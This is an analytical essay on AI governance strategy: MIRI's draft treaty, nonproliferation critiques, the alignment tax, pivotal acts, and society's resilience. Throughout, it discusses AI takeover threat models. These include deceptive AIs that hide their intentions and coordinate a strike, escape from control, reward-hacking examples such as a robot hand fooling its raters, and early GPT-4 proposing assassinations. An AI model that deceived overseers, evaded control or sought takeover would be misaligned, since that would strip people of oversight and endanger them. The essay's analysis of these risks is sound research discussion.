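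Barnett and Scher's immediate request is for an off switch, because even people who doubt that AI could take over may want the ability to stop it. Proliferation makes an off switch harder to build. A model that is useless for making weapons can still make it harder if the model helps people do AI research, since more groups would then have to stop.

The idea of a treaty is older. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) contained a draft moratorium based partly on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention. In November 2025 MIRI's technical governance team published a much more detailed draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The United States and China would sign first and other countries would join them. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) gives these limits:

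- Nobody may train a model with more than 10^24 operations.
- Training with more than 10^22 operations needs approval and monitoring.
- Nobody may use more than 10^23 operations to train an existing model further.
- Owners of more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or the equivalent, must move them to monitored sites.

The draft's ceiling on training computation is a tenth of the threshold in the EU's AI Act. Two models that anyone can already download, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, each took four or five times as much computation as the draft allows. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and are roughly what a well-funded university laboratory owns. Under the draft, people could keep using existing AI, and narrow applications such as medical diagnosis and self-driving cars would be exempt.

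The treaty would also restrict research on more efficient training methods, better AI chips and ways to train a model across many separate sites, which inspectors would struggle to detect. MIRI thinks only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI, so governments could check on them through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. A country could leave the treaty with 12 months' notice, during which the others would try to make sure it kept no means of building superintelligence. Anyone who tried to build it would face sanctions and, as a last resort, narrowly targeted cyber or military attacks.

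A council, at first made up of the United States and China, would decide by consensus, so each country could presumably block a finding against itself. The draft commits both countries to using their intelligence services, and each country's service is the main safeguard against cheating by the other.

MIRI insists on a worldwide halt because a partial one would leave the work to less cautious developers. It estimates that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but enforced nothing elsewhere, the next competitor would probably need a couple of years to catch up. David Abecassis, who helped draft the proposal, compares it to a defensive alliance between former enemies who face an urgent common threat.

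To act on this common interest, both governments would have to give up much more than they would to keep chips from terrorists. Each would sacrifice a possible economic and military advantage to avoid a danger that, by MIRI's account, neither took seriously enough in 2025. MIRI therefore suggests working up to a treaty in stages. The two governments would start with a pledge not to use AI against critical infrastructure, then give each other notice of major training runs and test inspection methods together.

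### Why MIRI considers no developer safe yet

Hendrycks and colleagues think a small minority of people must not have powerful AI. MIRI thinks nobody can yet build superintelligence responsibly, however good their intentions, because an AI's goals emerge from training and nobody can reliably read them in the weights or set them by hand.

As evidence that this matters, MIRI points to easier problems that companies have not solved. Users can still word requests so that a model gives answers its developer tried to prevent. Models exploit loopholes in their tasks and lie to users despite their developers' best efforts. MIRI expects harder problems to appear only once AI is so capable that people could not recover from a failure. Engineers usually make a technology safe by learning from accidents, but here they might not get a second attempt. MIRI thinks a licensing system would not help, because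 regulators don't know how to align superintelligence either.

A careful company might also lose its AI to a less careful developer. Barnett and Scher expect companies to develop advanced AI before they have security that can keep out foreign governments. If a company did build a superintelligence that obeyed it, MIRI fears that between one and ten people would hold unprecedented power.

Much depends on whether the worst alignment failures will come without warning. Today's failures are evidence that current methods are unreliable, but they also give developers a chance to respond. If misalignment keeps appearing early, leading companies might learn enough to correct it as they go. MIRI replies that stopping should not require certainty of disaster. In a 2023 survey at top AI conferences, 38 per cent of respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, at 10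 per cent or more if AI comes to outperform people at every task. MIRI considers a 10 per cent chance of extinction unacceptable and points out that the nuclear industry guards against far less likely accidents. This is a good argument for stopping if others will stop too, but it is much weaker if a halt would restrain only the careful developers.

### How far the nuclear comparison holds

The proposed treaty borrows heavily from nuclear and chemical arms control. Its basic prohibition follows the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Its plan to gather chips at a few sites follows START I, under which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to restrict and inspect their nuclear arsenals. Its short-notice inspections come from the Chemical Weapons Convention. MIRI cites the American Atomic Energy Act of 1946 as a precedent for limits on research, because the Act made some nuclear knowledge secret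 as soon as anyone produced it.

Governments have accepted each of these intrusions before, but usually for technologies that few businesses wanted. Barnett and Scher acknowledge that most earlier bans covered technologies with modest short-term benefits, while AI will be extremely useful long before countries must stop. A data centre that can train a dangerous model also does a lot of harmless work, and inspectors may struggle to tell dangerous training from harmless work.

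AI chips resemble enriched uranium in one important way, because few companies can make them. Nvidia designs most of them, and TSMC manufactures them on machines that only ASML produces. But in a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue that AI has no equivalent to the uranium bottleneck. The main techniques are well known, they write, and adversaries can match frontier capabilities within months. A finished model can also be copied using only storage space, whereas each additional nuclear bomb needs as much uranium as the first. Chips are a real bottleneck for anyone who wants to train a frontier model, but a much weaker one for someone who has downloaded a finished model, because running it takes far fewer chips than training it did.

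Even nuclear controls have sometimes delayed the spread of weapons without preventing it. North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 and tested its first bomb in 2006. A 21-year delay would be a great success for AI if researchers solved alignment in that time, but not if the danger were just as great at the end.

### Frontier targets and fixed-capability targets

The nuclear comparison also assumes that the controlled material stays scarce. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), the AI policy researcher Helen Toner wrote that the most advanced models cost more and more to train, but that once a model has reached a certain level of capability, matching it rapidly gets cheaper. A policy can therefore target either the most advanced systems of the day (a "frontier target") or a specific capability, such as helping a novice hack the American power grid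 or make smallpox in a garage (a "fixed-capability target").

Toner writes that an AI task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a laptop's high-end gaming chip a couple of years later. Toner compares this to a world in which technical progress keeps reducing the amount of uranium, and the degree of enrichment, needed for a small nuclear weapon. At first, governments could watch large uranium stocks and advanced enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch anyone with a big enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Over time, the controls would intrude on more people while stopping fewer weapons.

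MIRI's own figures lead to a similar result. If the computation needed for a given ability keeps falling by a factor of three each year, the limit on unmonitored chips has to fall just as fast to give the same protection. The limit of sixteen H100s would have to drop below one within three years. MIRI estimates that an H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer computers, so the limit would reach a single home computer in about three and a half to five years.

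Toner concludes that trying to keep dangerous capabilities from terrorists indefinitely is the wrong goal. Export controls cannot stop someone from putting eight chips in a basement, but they have a much better chance of reducing the number of countries and companies that own hundreds of thousands of the newest chips. Similarly, Toner thinks firmware that reports on chips might help verify an agreement between the United States and China but is unlikely to stop terrorists. If Toner is right, Hendrycks and colleagues are relying on chip controls to stop the small groups that such controls are least able to stop.

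### Enforcement that grows more intrusive

In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan respond to the journalist Derek Thompson, who argued that AI could produce dangers its developers had not foreseen and that this justified "extraordinary" government action. They judge how extraordinary an intervention is by three criteria. The first is whether it restricts people because of harm that officials expect, without evidence that the harm has occurred. The second is whether it burdens people who are not directly responsible, such as a company whose product a criminal might misuse. The third is whether it bypasses the normal process of government, for example through an emergency declaration. An intervention doesn't need to meet all three to count as extraordinary, but the more it meets, the better its justification should be.

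Some critics of restricting access to capable AI consider voluntary tests before release fairly mild and chip export controls modest, but they object to what would have to follow. If open-weight models, which anyone can download, are only months behind the best, then keeping a dangerous capability out of circulation means restricting them, and perhaps customers' access to other models too. The government would need to license releases and might end up controlling which research people could publish. Countries did not have to rebuild the nuclear regime every few years, but an AI regime would need new powers as each capability got cheaper. These critics ask supporters to say in advance where they would stop, and whether, for instance, they would prevent AI researchers from moving to another country.

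A US government action soon tested the three marks. Lawfare reported that the Trump administration, fearing cyberattacks, banned worldwide access to Anthropic's Mythos model and the public release of OpenAI's latest model, then lifted both restrictions at the end of June 2026. The action was precautionary, it fell on the companies and their customers, and it came from the executive. Lifting the restrictions showed that such powers do not always grow. But both companies were American and controlled access to their own models. The administration could not have withdrawn an open-weight model in the same way.

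MIRI's treaty has the first two marks as well. It would restrict scientists and university laboratories that have harmed nobody, because of a catastrophe that has not happened. It differs on the third, since governments would negotiate it openly and could amend or leave it. MIRI accepts that controls introduced too late would have to be broader, and sees this as a reason to stop early. Once someone has trained a model that is dangerous to run, inspectors have to watch what people run as well as what they train.

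MIRI also thinks a world without the treaty would be more likely to become authoritarian, because a few people in one company could end up controlling a superintelligence. This argument persuades only people who expect superintelligence fairly soon, since anyone else is comparing the treaty with ordinary life. In *Locked Down*, Anton Leicht expects a conflict between security officials who cannot tolerate superintelligence "in everyone's pocket" and people who find the likely remedies almost as appalling.

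Kapoor and Narayanan compare AI controls with the American government's attempts to restrict encryption software in the 1990s. Officials feared that criminals would use it to communicate in secret, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released such software. Courts and later officials removed the restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping. The case shows that governments can overlook a technology's benefits. It is a weaker guide to handling an AI that could help someone start a pandemic, because strong encryption never threatened harm on that scale.

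They also consider nonproliferation brittle, because a single discovery that greatly reduced the computation needed for training could defeat it. The damage would be worse if society had relied on nonproliferation and neglected other defences. *An International Agreement* mentions one such discovery, the transformer, which is the network design behind today's language models. It is estimated to have cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress.

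### What the critics accept and what they leave out

Toner, Kapoor and Narayanan all accept that a short delay can be useful. Toner supports the current practice of keeping new frontier models private because it gives society an "adaptation buffer", or time to prepare. Kapoor and Narayanan agree that testing before release can give defenders more time. Toner adds that many supporters of nonproliferation, when pressed, want open releases delayed by only a year or two. She suspects that they talk about terrorists because AI takeover sounds "wacky", and that this makes them seem to favour permanent surveillance when they do not.

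Delay reduces risk even if nobody uses the time to prepare, because it removes some of the person-years that Sotos counted. But if the yearly danger is just as high afterwards, delay is likely to postpone the catastrophe rather than prevent it.

As Toner acknowledges, much of her criticism does not apply to a ban on the largest training runs, because such a ban is a frontier target. These runs need thousands of specialised chips, which are hard to hide. However, MIRI wants its halt to keep everyone below a fixed level of ability for decades, so it would become a fixed-capability target as training methods improved. The treaty's restrictions on research are meant to prevent this. In Toner's imaginary world, they would amount to a ban on finding ways to make a bomb from less uranium. If the restrictions worked, the chip limits could stay where they were. But research is much harder to detect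 than a data centre, and a few successful violators could share their results with everyone. The argument is therefore stronger for a pause of a few years than for one of several decades. MIRI thinks a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might not leave enough time to solve alignment.

Toner also leaves AI takeover out of her argument, because people have long experience of adapting to dangerous tools but none of dealing with machines more capable than themselves. *Open Questions On Open Weights*, a 2026 essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, uses a similar distinction to decide when governments should act before anything has gone wrong. A superintelligence that meant to take over would hide its intentions until it could win, so waiting for a first attack would be foolish. Criminals and terrorists are more likely to give a warning, because AI will probably make a biological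 attack twice as deadly before it makes one a thousand times as deadly. The essay predicts that governments will ban open-weight models after the first small disaster, and concludes that campaigners should not use their limited political influence to push for a ban now. The AI Futures Project's *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to an earlier essay by Kapoor and Narayanan, argues more generally against waiting until a risk is immediate to prepare for it.

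The essay admits that biological attacks are rare and AI progress is fast, so the first serious attempt might come when AI is already far more dangerous. A late ban also cannot recall the model that the attackers used, though it can stop the next release. Toner warns that people might later find techniques that suddenly make models already in circulation much better at hacking.

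## The case for solving safety first and defending with safe AI

People who put technical work first think any delay is best used to develop a cheap and reliable way to build AI that does what its developers intend. Careless developers would adopt it, because hardly anyone wants an AI that disobeys them. Malicious developers would remain, but careful ones would have more money, more chips and better AI, which they could use to find and block attacks.

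A published safety method stays available to anyone who wants it, while a limit on chips has to become stricter as training gets cheaper. The method also doesn't require every government to agree. But this approach depends on careless developers using the method and on careful ones being able to defend against everyone else.

### The alignment tax

In *Alignment Tax*, markovial and Dakara describe the alignment tax as the extra developer time, compute, money or lost performance involved in making an AI system aligned. They expect the tax to fall between two extremes. If it were zero, nobody would have a reason to deploy an unaligned system. If it were at its maximum, aligning a system would make it useless, and people would have to choose between an unaligned AI and none.

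Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, distinguishes between reducing the alignment tax and getting developers to pay it. Reducing it is technical work, in which researchers either favour kinds of AI that are easier to align or find less burdensome ways to align the existing kinds. Getting developers to pay it is governance, and can be done by persuading them one at a time or by arranging for them all to pay together. Each approach makes the other easier. A law that adds 5 per cent to the cost of a model will meet less resistance than one that doubles it, and a company gives up less by paying if its rivals have to pay too.

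The tax may even be negative for some safety work. Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023), in *Safeguarding the safeguards*, point out that an AI that does what its developer intends is also a better product. One common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training favours the kind they prefer. It made OpenAI's GPT-4 more useful, so users were probably more willing to pay for it. Even careless companies will do this work without a law requiring it.

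However, an AI that is safe enough to sell may still be able to cause a catastrophe. Karnofsky (2022), in *Racing through a minefield*, argues that making an AI robustly safe could take much more effort than making it commercially viable, and a different kind of effort. Developers can train away the misbehaviour they see, but this may only teach the AI to behave well while people can still stop it. Karnofsky calls this the "King Lear problem", after the king who learned what his daughters were like only after he had given them his power. A careless company could therefore fix everything its customers complain about, believe it had done enough safety work, and still have a dangerous system.

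### Whether later builders would copy the first safe design

Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, argues that later developers will probably use the same safety methods as the first, even if no law requires it. Training a powerful AI will probably cost far more than running it, so most organisations will buy or license a copy of the first one. A government that insists on having its own will probably copy the original training method closely, because a failed training run would be extremely expensive. Developers will also use the first AI to help build the next, which should then be about as well aligned. Reckless groups will eventually be able to afford a system as good as the first, but Hubinger expects the leaders' systems to be so much better by then that a reckless group's AI would no longer threaten humanity's survival.

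If Hubinger is right, either nearly all powerful AIs will be aligned or nearly none will. Research on the first design would then matter a great deal, but a hidden flaw would spread as easily as a sound method. Hubinger thinks deceptive AIs built the same way could easily cooperate and wait for a moment to act together, so people might get no early warning.

One objection is that a second group might skip expensive parts of the recipe that don't improve everyday performance. Hubinger answers that every developer will want an aligned system, and that copying whatever worked before is the easiest and least risky way to get one. This is convincing for a step mixed into training, since leaving it out might ruin the whole run. It is less convincing for a separate step at the end, such as several months of testing before release, which a company in a hurry can drop without putting the model at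 risk.

Another objection is that organisations may start from the same algorithms but train on different data for different jobs, and alignment may depend on this later training. Hubinger thinks later training mostly directs a general system to a particular task, without changing whether it is aligned. That might be true of ordinary customisation, but a malicious person would use later training to change what the model is willing to do.

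Hubinger's point about reckless latecomers also applies only to dangers that require a system close to the frontier, such as a struggle between AIs. It does not cover someone trying to design a pathogen, who needs only a system that is good enough at biology.

### Karnofsky's deployment problem

Karnofsky's "deployment problem" is the question of what a company should do if it is about to build an extremely powerful AI and takes the risk of misalignment seriously. The company may cause a catastrophe itself if it hurries, but a less cautious developer may get there first if it waits. Even if the company makes its own AI both powerful and safe, others may still be building dangerous ones. Karnofsky compares the problem to a race through a minefield in which a single mine could endanger all the racers.

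He hopes that at every moment cautious developers and governments will together be able to "contain" incautious developers, either by stopping them from deploying misaligned AI or by stopping that AI from causing a catastrophe. He thinks cautious developers will probably need powerful AI of their own for this, because if they all stopped developing AI, the incautious ones would end up with the best systems. He lists six kinds of action that could help, only one of which is purely technical.

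| Action | What it involves | Kind of work |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | Building AI with limited aims, using some AIs to check others, and examining a system's internal workings | Technical |
| Threat assessment | Measuring how dangerous AI systems are and demonstrating it to other people | Mostly technical |
| Avoiding races | Agreements between companies or countries, up to and including mergers | Governance |
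| Selective information sharing | Spreading safety methods widely, showing capabilities to a few people, and keeping weights secret | Both |
| Global monitoring | Finding dangerous projects anywhere in the world and stopping them | Mostly governance |
| Defensive deployment | Using AI, once it is safe, to reduce the danger from other developers' AI | Both |

Threat assessment may require unusual experiments, such as training a model to show a dangerous pattern of behaviour while keeping it too weak to do real harm. Good evidence of danger could persuade other developers to slow down. Evidence that the danger is low would let careful developers move faster and stay ahead.

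If two companies are racing only because each fears the other, both could slow down by merging or agreeing to share safety research. They would have to design either arrangement carefully to avoid breaking antitrust law.

Deciding what information to share is hard because the same facts can both help and harm. A demonstration that alarms regulators may also excite a rival government, and research on how to make a system safe may reveal how to build it. The case for keeping model weights secret is clearer, but Karnofsky thinks protecting them from a state's hackers could take much better security than a company would normally buy.

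Karnofsky imagines monitoring emerging gradually. Researchers develop tests for dangerous AI, and the leading companies promise not to build or deploy systems that fail them. Employees and investors press newer companies to make the same promise. Governments later write similar rules into regulations and treaties, and look for secret projects much as the United States looks for signs of nuclear weapons programmes. If a catastrophe seemed imminent, governments might have to act on limited information, using sanctions, cyberattacks or military force.

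Safe AI could do alignment research, find and fix security holes, and let rival projects check on each other without revealing their secrets. A misaligned AI might also have more difficulty gaining money and allies if it had to compete with equally capable safe AIs. For this to work, safe AI must reach many users quickly, so Karnofsky wants developers to deploy a system urgently once they are confident it is safe.

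Even if alignment research went very well, the other five kinds of action would still be needed. Karnofsky supposes that a safe and powerful AI takes only about 10 per cent more effort than a dangerous one, and still finds the situation "nerve-wracking" because so many developers might not make that effort. If 50 developers decide independently and each has a 95 per cent chance of making the effort, the chance that they all do is about 8 per cent. In a race, the extra effort could also use up a company's entire lead, since 10 per cent of a two-year project is about ten weeks.

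In a longer version of the plan, a hypothetical company called Magma can build transformative AI within a year and has between six months and two years before anyone else can. Magma works with an international agency that tracks AI projects and tries to shut down dangerous ones. It spends the first phase on alignment and security, then uses its safe AI to protect against others and to help build better safe AI. If that fails, the agency may ask governments to suppress dangerous projects by force. As a last resort, Magma might deploy an AI with a real chance of being catastrophically misaligned, because it expects someone else to deploy a worse one. The plan includes a warning about this option, since any company is likely to think the world would be better off if it acted first. The scenario is a favourable case because it assumes that the company and the agency are competent, well-meaning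 and trust each other.

### The pivotal act

Some researchers have hoped that the first developer to succeed in building powerful AI could make most of these efforts unnecessary through a pivotal act, an action that prevents anyone else from building dangerous AI. Yudkowsky's usual example is using an aligned AI to melt all the world's GPUs, the chips used to train and run AI, though he does not mean this as a literal plan.

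The argument for such an act has three steps, as Critch (2022), in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions*, sets it out:

1. AGI could cause human extinction if its developers do not align it with great care.
2. If the first group to build a safe AGI lets other projects continue, one of them will probably build an unsafe AGI that causes extinction.
3. The first group should therefore use its AGI to destroy the hardware that other groups need.

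If this worked, the number of capable developers would stop growing almost immediately after the first one appeared. Nobody would have to negotiate a treaty, persuade a careless company to accept the alignment tax or search for hidden chips. This strongly appealed to people who thought governments would never act in time.

It would, however, make the technical problem much harder. *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch's sequel, quotes Yudkowsky's argument that no "pivotal weak act" exists, because an AI too weak to be dangerous is also too weak to stop every other AI project in the world. The first developer would therefore have to align an AI strong enough to overpower everybody else, and get it right before using it.

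Critch accepts the first two steps, but would reword the second to say that "the world" lets other projects continue, because a single company need not do everything itself. He argues that a company will probably develop other surprising abilities before it has AGI. It can show these to influential people who did not believe them possible, who can then help bring in regulation. The sequel, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, recommends pivotal processes, in which many people and institutions contribute to a change of course. This alternative needs more coordination but less extreme risk-taking.

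Critch also thinks merely planning a pivotal act would do harm. A company that intended to wreck its rivals' computers would have trouble hiring trustworthy people and working with outsiders. Employees who left would talk about the plan, and rivals would fear for their property and perhaps their lives, and would race harder. Critch does want humanity to be able to disable hardware in an emergency, such as an AI escaping onto the internet, but he doesn't want AI companies to be the ones preparing to do it.

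One reader answered that people who favour a pivotal act already know governments would be better placed to act but don't expect to persuade them, and that "Humanity should do X" is not a plan. The disagreement is largely about whether good evidence would move governments. Another reader described a trade-off between technical and political ability, in which having less of one requires more of the other. Someone who could build a perfectly aligned superintelligence in a basement would need no political support, and a ruler with unlimited political power would need no technology. Neither is plausible, so a realistic plan needs some of both.

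A pivotal act would still be a kind of governance. A company that carried one out would impose a worldwide ban of its own choosing, without legislative debate or the possibility of appeal to a court. If a government did it, the act would closely resemble the treaty enforcement that MIRI proposes, but without other countries' agreement.

### What alignment achieves without a pivotal act

Some campaigners for regulation conclude that, if nobody intends a pivotal act, solving alignment would do little to reduce the risk of extinction, because a safe AI does not by itself prevent anyone from building an unsafe one. They argue that the world would still need rules that kept every irresponsible developer away from advanced AI, and that governments able to enforce those rules could also apply them to the leading companies. Nobody would then have powerful AI, so alignment would not be needed for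 protection.

The two policies are less alike than this suggests. A rule that lets a few supervised developers continue requires less of the great powers than a complete ban does, and the developers' AI could help enforce it. But such a rule is safe only if those developers can control what they build, so, unlike a complete ban, it depends on alignment research.

In *Handling destructive technology*, Christiano (2016) accepts that solving the control problem would only delay the need for global coordination, but thinks it would be well worth doing. On this argument, alignment makes no difference if the world learns to manage destructive technologies before powerful AI arrives, because nobody will then be able to build unsafe AI, or if the world never learns, because some later invention will destroy it anyway. Alignment matters if people survive the arrival of AI and learn to coordinate before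 the next great danger. Christiano thinks AI could make coordination much easier. A critic doubted that the chance of learning in time was close to one half, because AI could also speed up the invention of new dangers. Alignment research would still buy time, though its value would depend on how governments used that time.

Seth Herd, who works on alignment and is fairly optimistic about solving it, fears that success could leave the world very unstable. Herd expects the first AGIs to follow the orders of whoever controls them, partly because that is easier than giving an AI good values and partly because people in charge like power. If progress is fairly slow, the first AGI will not be able to stop rival projects with something as simple as melting their chips. It would have to break into their computers and then watch the whole world for new projects. That could fail or lead to nuclear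 war, so the AGI's owners might not dare to try.

More and more people would then acquire AGIs that could improve themselves. Sooner or later, someone would tell their AGI to hide, build its own factories, grow more capable and take over. Herd compares this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by betraying the others, whatever the others do, although all would be better off if nobody did. In this case the number of players would keep growing, and there would be no second round because the first to attack would probably win. The nuclear standoff is similar but has only nine participants so far.

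Whether AGI owners face a prisoner's dilemma depends on what they want. An owner who wants to rule the world gains by attacking even if everyone else is peaceful, while one who would rather live in peace gains by attacking only if another owner is about to attack. If all the owners preferred peace, inspections and credible promises could keep them safe, because none would have a reason to attack first. A single owner who wants to rule could ruin this arrangement, and the more owners there are, the more likely it is that one of them wants to.

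Herd thinks a handful of governments with such systems could survive for a while, though not indefinitely. He hopes that the first people to talk to a superhuman AI about world politics will be frightened enough to declare a worldwide moratorium on further AGI projects. They would share the benefits of their own AGI so that other countries accept the moratorium, and use it to enforce the moratorium with as little force as possible. Even if the technical work succeeded, then, governments would still need nonproliferation, but they would have better tools for enforcing it.

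### Whether the first strike wins

One reader found a contradiction in Herd's argument, which says both that a pivotal act would be too difficult and that the first to attack wins. An attacker's victory would last only if they could stop others from building a rival AI later, and an attack that achieves this is a pivotal act. If such an attack is possible, the careful developer who gets AGI first could carry it out, and if it is impossible, nobody has much to gain by striking first.

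Herd replied that an act can succeed even if it is very hard to carry out. In a slow takeoff it might be bloody, so decent people would delay while somebody worse went ahead. This defends part of the argument, since a careful government and a fanatic may both be able to launch the same attack, but only the fanatic will accept millions of deaths. But it doesn't show that the attack would work. If destroying every rival is as hard as Herd's account of pivotal acts suggests, most attackers will fail, which should discourage anyone who cares about surviving.

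The phrase "pivotal act" also covers two different aims. Preventing others from taking control for the next few years may be much easier than gaining permanent control. A few careful governments acting together might manage the first even if they couldn't do the second.

Byrnes (2022), in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, comes to a similarly gloomy view by a different route. He is concerned with an AGI that has escaped human control, and asks whether powerful good AGIs could stop it. He gives several reasons why they might not:

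- Attack may be easier than defence.
- People may not trust even a good AGI with the freedom it would need.
- The defenders may lack resources.
- In some cases the only effective defence may be to prevent the bad AGI from existing at all.

Careful developers would normally make an AGI "corrigible", meaning that it lets people correct it or switch it off, and would want a person to approve its important decisions. Waiting for approval would slow it down against an AGI that has escaped control, which does not have to wait. Its owners could let it act without permission so that it responds faster, but they would then have to be certain that it was good.

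Byrnes doubts that better cybersecurity, global coordination or a more resilient society would solve the problem. The remaining options he considers are forcibly preventing anyone from building AGI, relying on friendly AGIs that do not wait for human approval, and building an enormous defence system after an AI has caused a catastrophe. He thinks people are unlikely to manage any of them.

Otto and SammyDMartin (2025) argue in *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* that alignment alone may also leave a threat. They describe one AI that infiltrates many systems before a coordinated strike, and another that attacks through existing weaknesses before its developer has deployed it. They propose separate defences for computer networks, biology and physical infrastructure. But defenders have to obey laws that attackers can ignore. For example, a defensive AI cannot lawfully break into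 a stranger's computer to check whether a dangerous AI is running there. Governments could legalise such searches, though many people would object to them.

In a comment on *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, Herd argues that nuclear weapons are the greatest danger, because they already exist and an AI would only have to trick or provoke somebody into using them. Unlike in most attacks, the attacker would not need to overcome the defenders' AI.

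There are also reasons to doubt that attackers have such an advantage. Critics of Herd accept that attack is probably easier than defence in biology, but see no reason to assume the same of every field. A reader of Critch's essay asked why safe AI could not protect people by speeding up vaccines, threatening retaliation or helping rivals to reach agreements. The leading safe project would start with more resources and could use them to grow faster, so attack would have to be far easier than defence to overcome that lead. The same reader acknowledged that time and money spent on safety might slow the leader so much that a less cautious project overtook it. How well defenders would do therefore depends partly on the size of this alignment tax.

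Deterrence may improve as the number of players grows, because an aggressor has to fear all the others. But the attacker Herd describes is hiding, perhaps with an AGI in an underground factory, and might not care whether anyone else survives.

The first AIs to attempt a takeover may also be too weak to succeed. Otto and SammyDMartin suggest that an AI that expects its developer to replace it within months might try despite poor odds, since it would otherwise lose its only chance. A failed attempt would do some damage but would give governments evidence while they could still act on it. This suggestion conflicts with Hubinger's expectation that similar AIs would wait and strike together.

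### How alignment work can backfire

Guest and his colleagues support alignment research and think its benefits can far outweigh its dangers, but they describe four ways it could increase the risk. One is that it may speed up AI progress more than it improves safety. A more useful model earns more money, which pays for a more powerful successor, and safety research sometimes produces ideas that make AI more capable. Even warnings can have this effect, because people learn from them how powerful AI may become. OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic were all founded partly out of concern about large-scale risks from AI.

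Alignment work can also give people a false sense of security. In one experiment, people trained a robot hand to grasp objects by rating videos of its attempts. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object, so that it only looked as if it was holding the object. Someone deciding whether to release a far more capable system could be fooled in the same way. Governments may also see a method work on today's systems, decide they need not prepare, and then find that it fails on later ones.

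Alignment helps malicious developers, which Guest and colleagues call the "bad principal problem". The principal is the person or organisation whose intentions the AI follows. Better alignment makes the AI more obedient to a malicious principal and less likely to turn against them, so a dictator who would otherwise be afraid to use it may do so.

An early version of GPT-4 shows how much an AI's safety depends on whose wishes it follows. OpenAI had trained it to be as helpful as possible to users but not yet to refuse harmful requests. When a tester pretended to be a radical who wanted to slow AI progress, the model suggested assassinating leading figures in the field and named them. OpenAI trained the released model to refuse such requests, so aligning the model further with the developer's wishes made it safer.

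Guest and colleagues mostly suggest governance remedies. They recommend licences for developing powerful AI, along with controls on compute and weights much like those Hendrycks and colleagues propose. They consider it more important to keep malicious groups from getting a model that someone else has trained than from training their own, since retraining a finished model costs so little.

Their "dangerous valley problem" affects careless developers, and arises because a developer receives much of the benefit from deploying an AI but bears only part of the harm from a catastrophe. Suppose deployment would benefit the developer by 10 and society as a whole, including the developer, by 30. A catastrophe would cause society 1,000 in harm, including 50 to the developer. A selfish developer will deploy the system if the chance of catastrophe is below 20 per cent, but society gains only if it is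 below 3 per cent.

If the chance of catastrophe is 30 per cent, the developer keeps the system switched off and nobody suffers. If researchers reduce the chance to 10 per cent, the developer deploys the much safer system, and society can expect a net loss of 70. At 1 per cent, society could expect a net gain of 20. Partial success in alignment can therefore be worse than none if only fear of an accident was holding the developer back.

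A licensing authority could refuse to let a developer deploy a system until the risk was low enough for society, and rules that took away part of a developer's most extreme profits would reduce the temptation to deploy too early. Limiting the number of developers would also help, because any one of them could deploy a system that the others consider too dangerous. But a government can face the same temptation as developers if it expects a large economic or military gain and knows that other countries would suffer much of the damage. It may then approve a system that is safe enough for its own purposes but too dangerous for everyone else.

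## The case for preparing society for AI that will spread

Licences, chip controls and alignment research all act on the people who build AI. Some writers expect a few builders to escape all of these measures, because a dangerous capability keeps getting cheaper to reproduce once it exists. They think governments can delay the spread of such capabilities but not prevent it, and should put most of their effort into making that spread less harmful. For example, a water company with well-defended computers is safer from an attacker using AI, whether the attacker stole the model, downloaded it or trained it.

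This aim is usually called "resilience", which RAND (2026) defines as the ability to withstand shocks, adapt and recover. The word has become fashionable and rather vague. More than 50 experts gave their views for ITPro's *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?* and did not entirely agree on what it means.

### The adaptation buffer

Toner proposes that governments concentrate on using the "adaptation buffer" well. For any given capability, this is the period that begins when people can clearly foresee that AI will soon have it and ends when AI with that capability is widely available. During this period, defenders know roughly what attackers will be able to do and have time to prepare.

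Toner thought in 2025 that one such buffer had already begun. OpenAI had reported that its Deep Research system was close to giving novices meaningful help in making known biological threats. That buffer may now be ending. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, reports that people can consistently get around the safeguards on models with advanced biological and chemical abilities.

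Governments and companies can lengthen a buffer by making it end later or start earlier. It ends later if companies keep new frontier models private for a while, so that comparable open models appear only months or years afterward. It starts earlier if forecasting improves. Toner praises "uplift trials", in which a company measures how much its model helps people with a task such as making a bioweapon.

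Suppose hospitals need 24 months to secure their computers against a new kind of attack, but the AI that enables the attack spreads 12 months after anyone foresees the danger. The hospitals are then exposed for a year. Delaying the spread by six months and forecasting the danger six months earlier would together close the gap. The delay would also deprive people of the AI's legitimate uses for six months. Forecasting earlier avoids that drawback, but it helps only if somebody acts on the forecast.

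Toner, who is not an expert in cybersecurity or biosecurity, offers only a sketch of how to use the time. Governments could help the companies that run critical infrastructure rework their security against hacking, and could plan how the economy would recover from a major attack. They could also prepare for engineered disease by funding antivirals that work on many viruses, stockpiling protective equipment, expanding disease monitoring and requiring DNA suppliers to screen orders.

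Much of this work does not involve AI, so the proposal is broader than Karnofsky's defensive deployment. Toner thinks that giving defenders newer models than attackers will work to some extent in some cases, while some people argue that it will always keep defenders safe. But defenders have to prepare before they can use a better model. A hospital gains nothing from an AI that finds flaws in its software if nobody there can fix them.

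### Avoidance, defence and remedy

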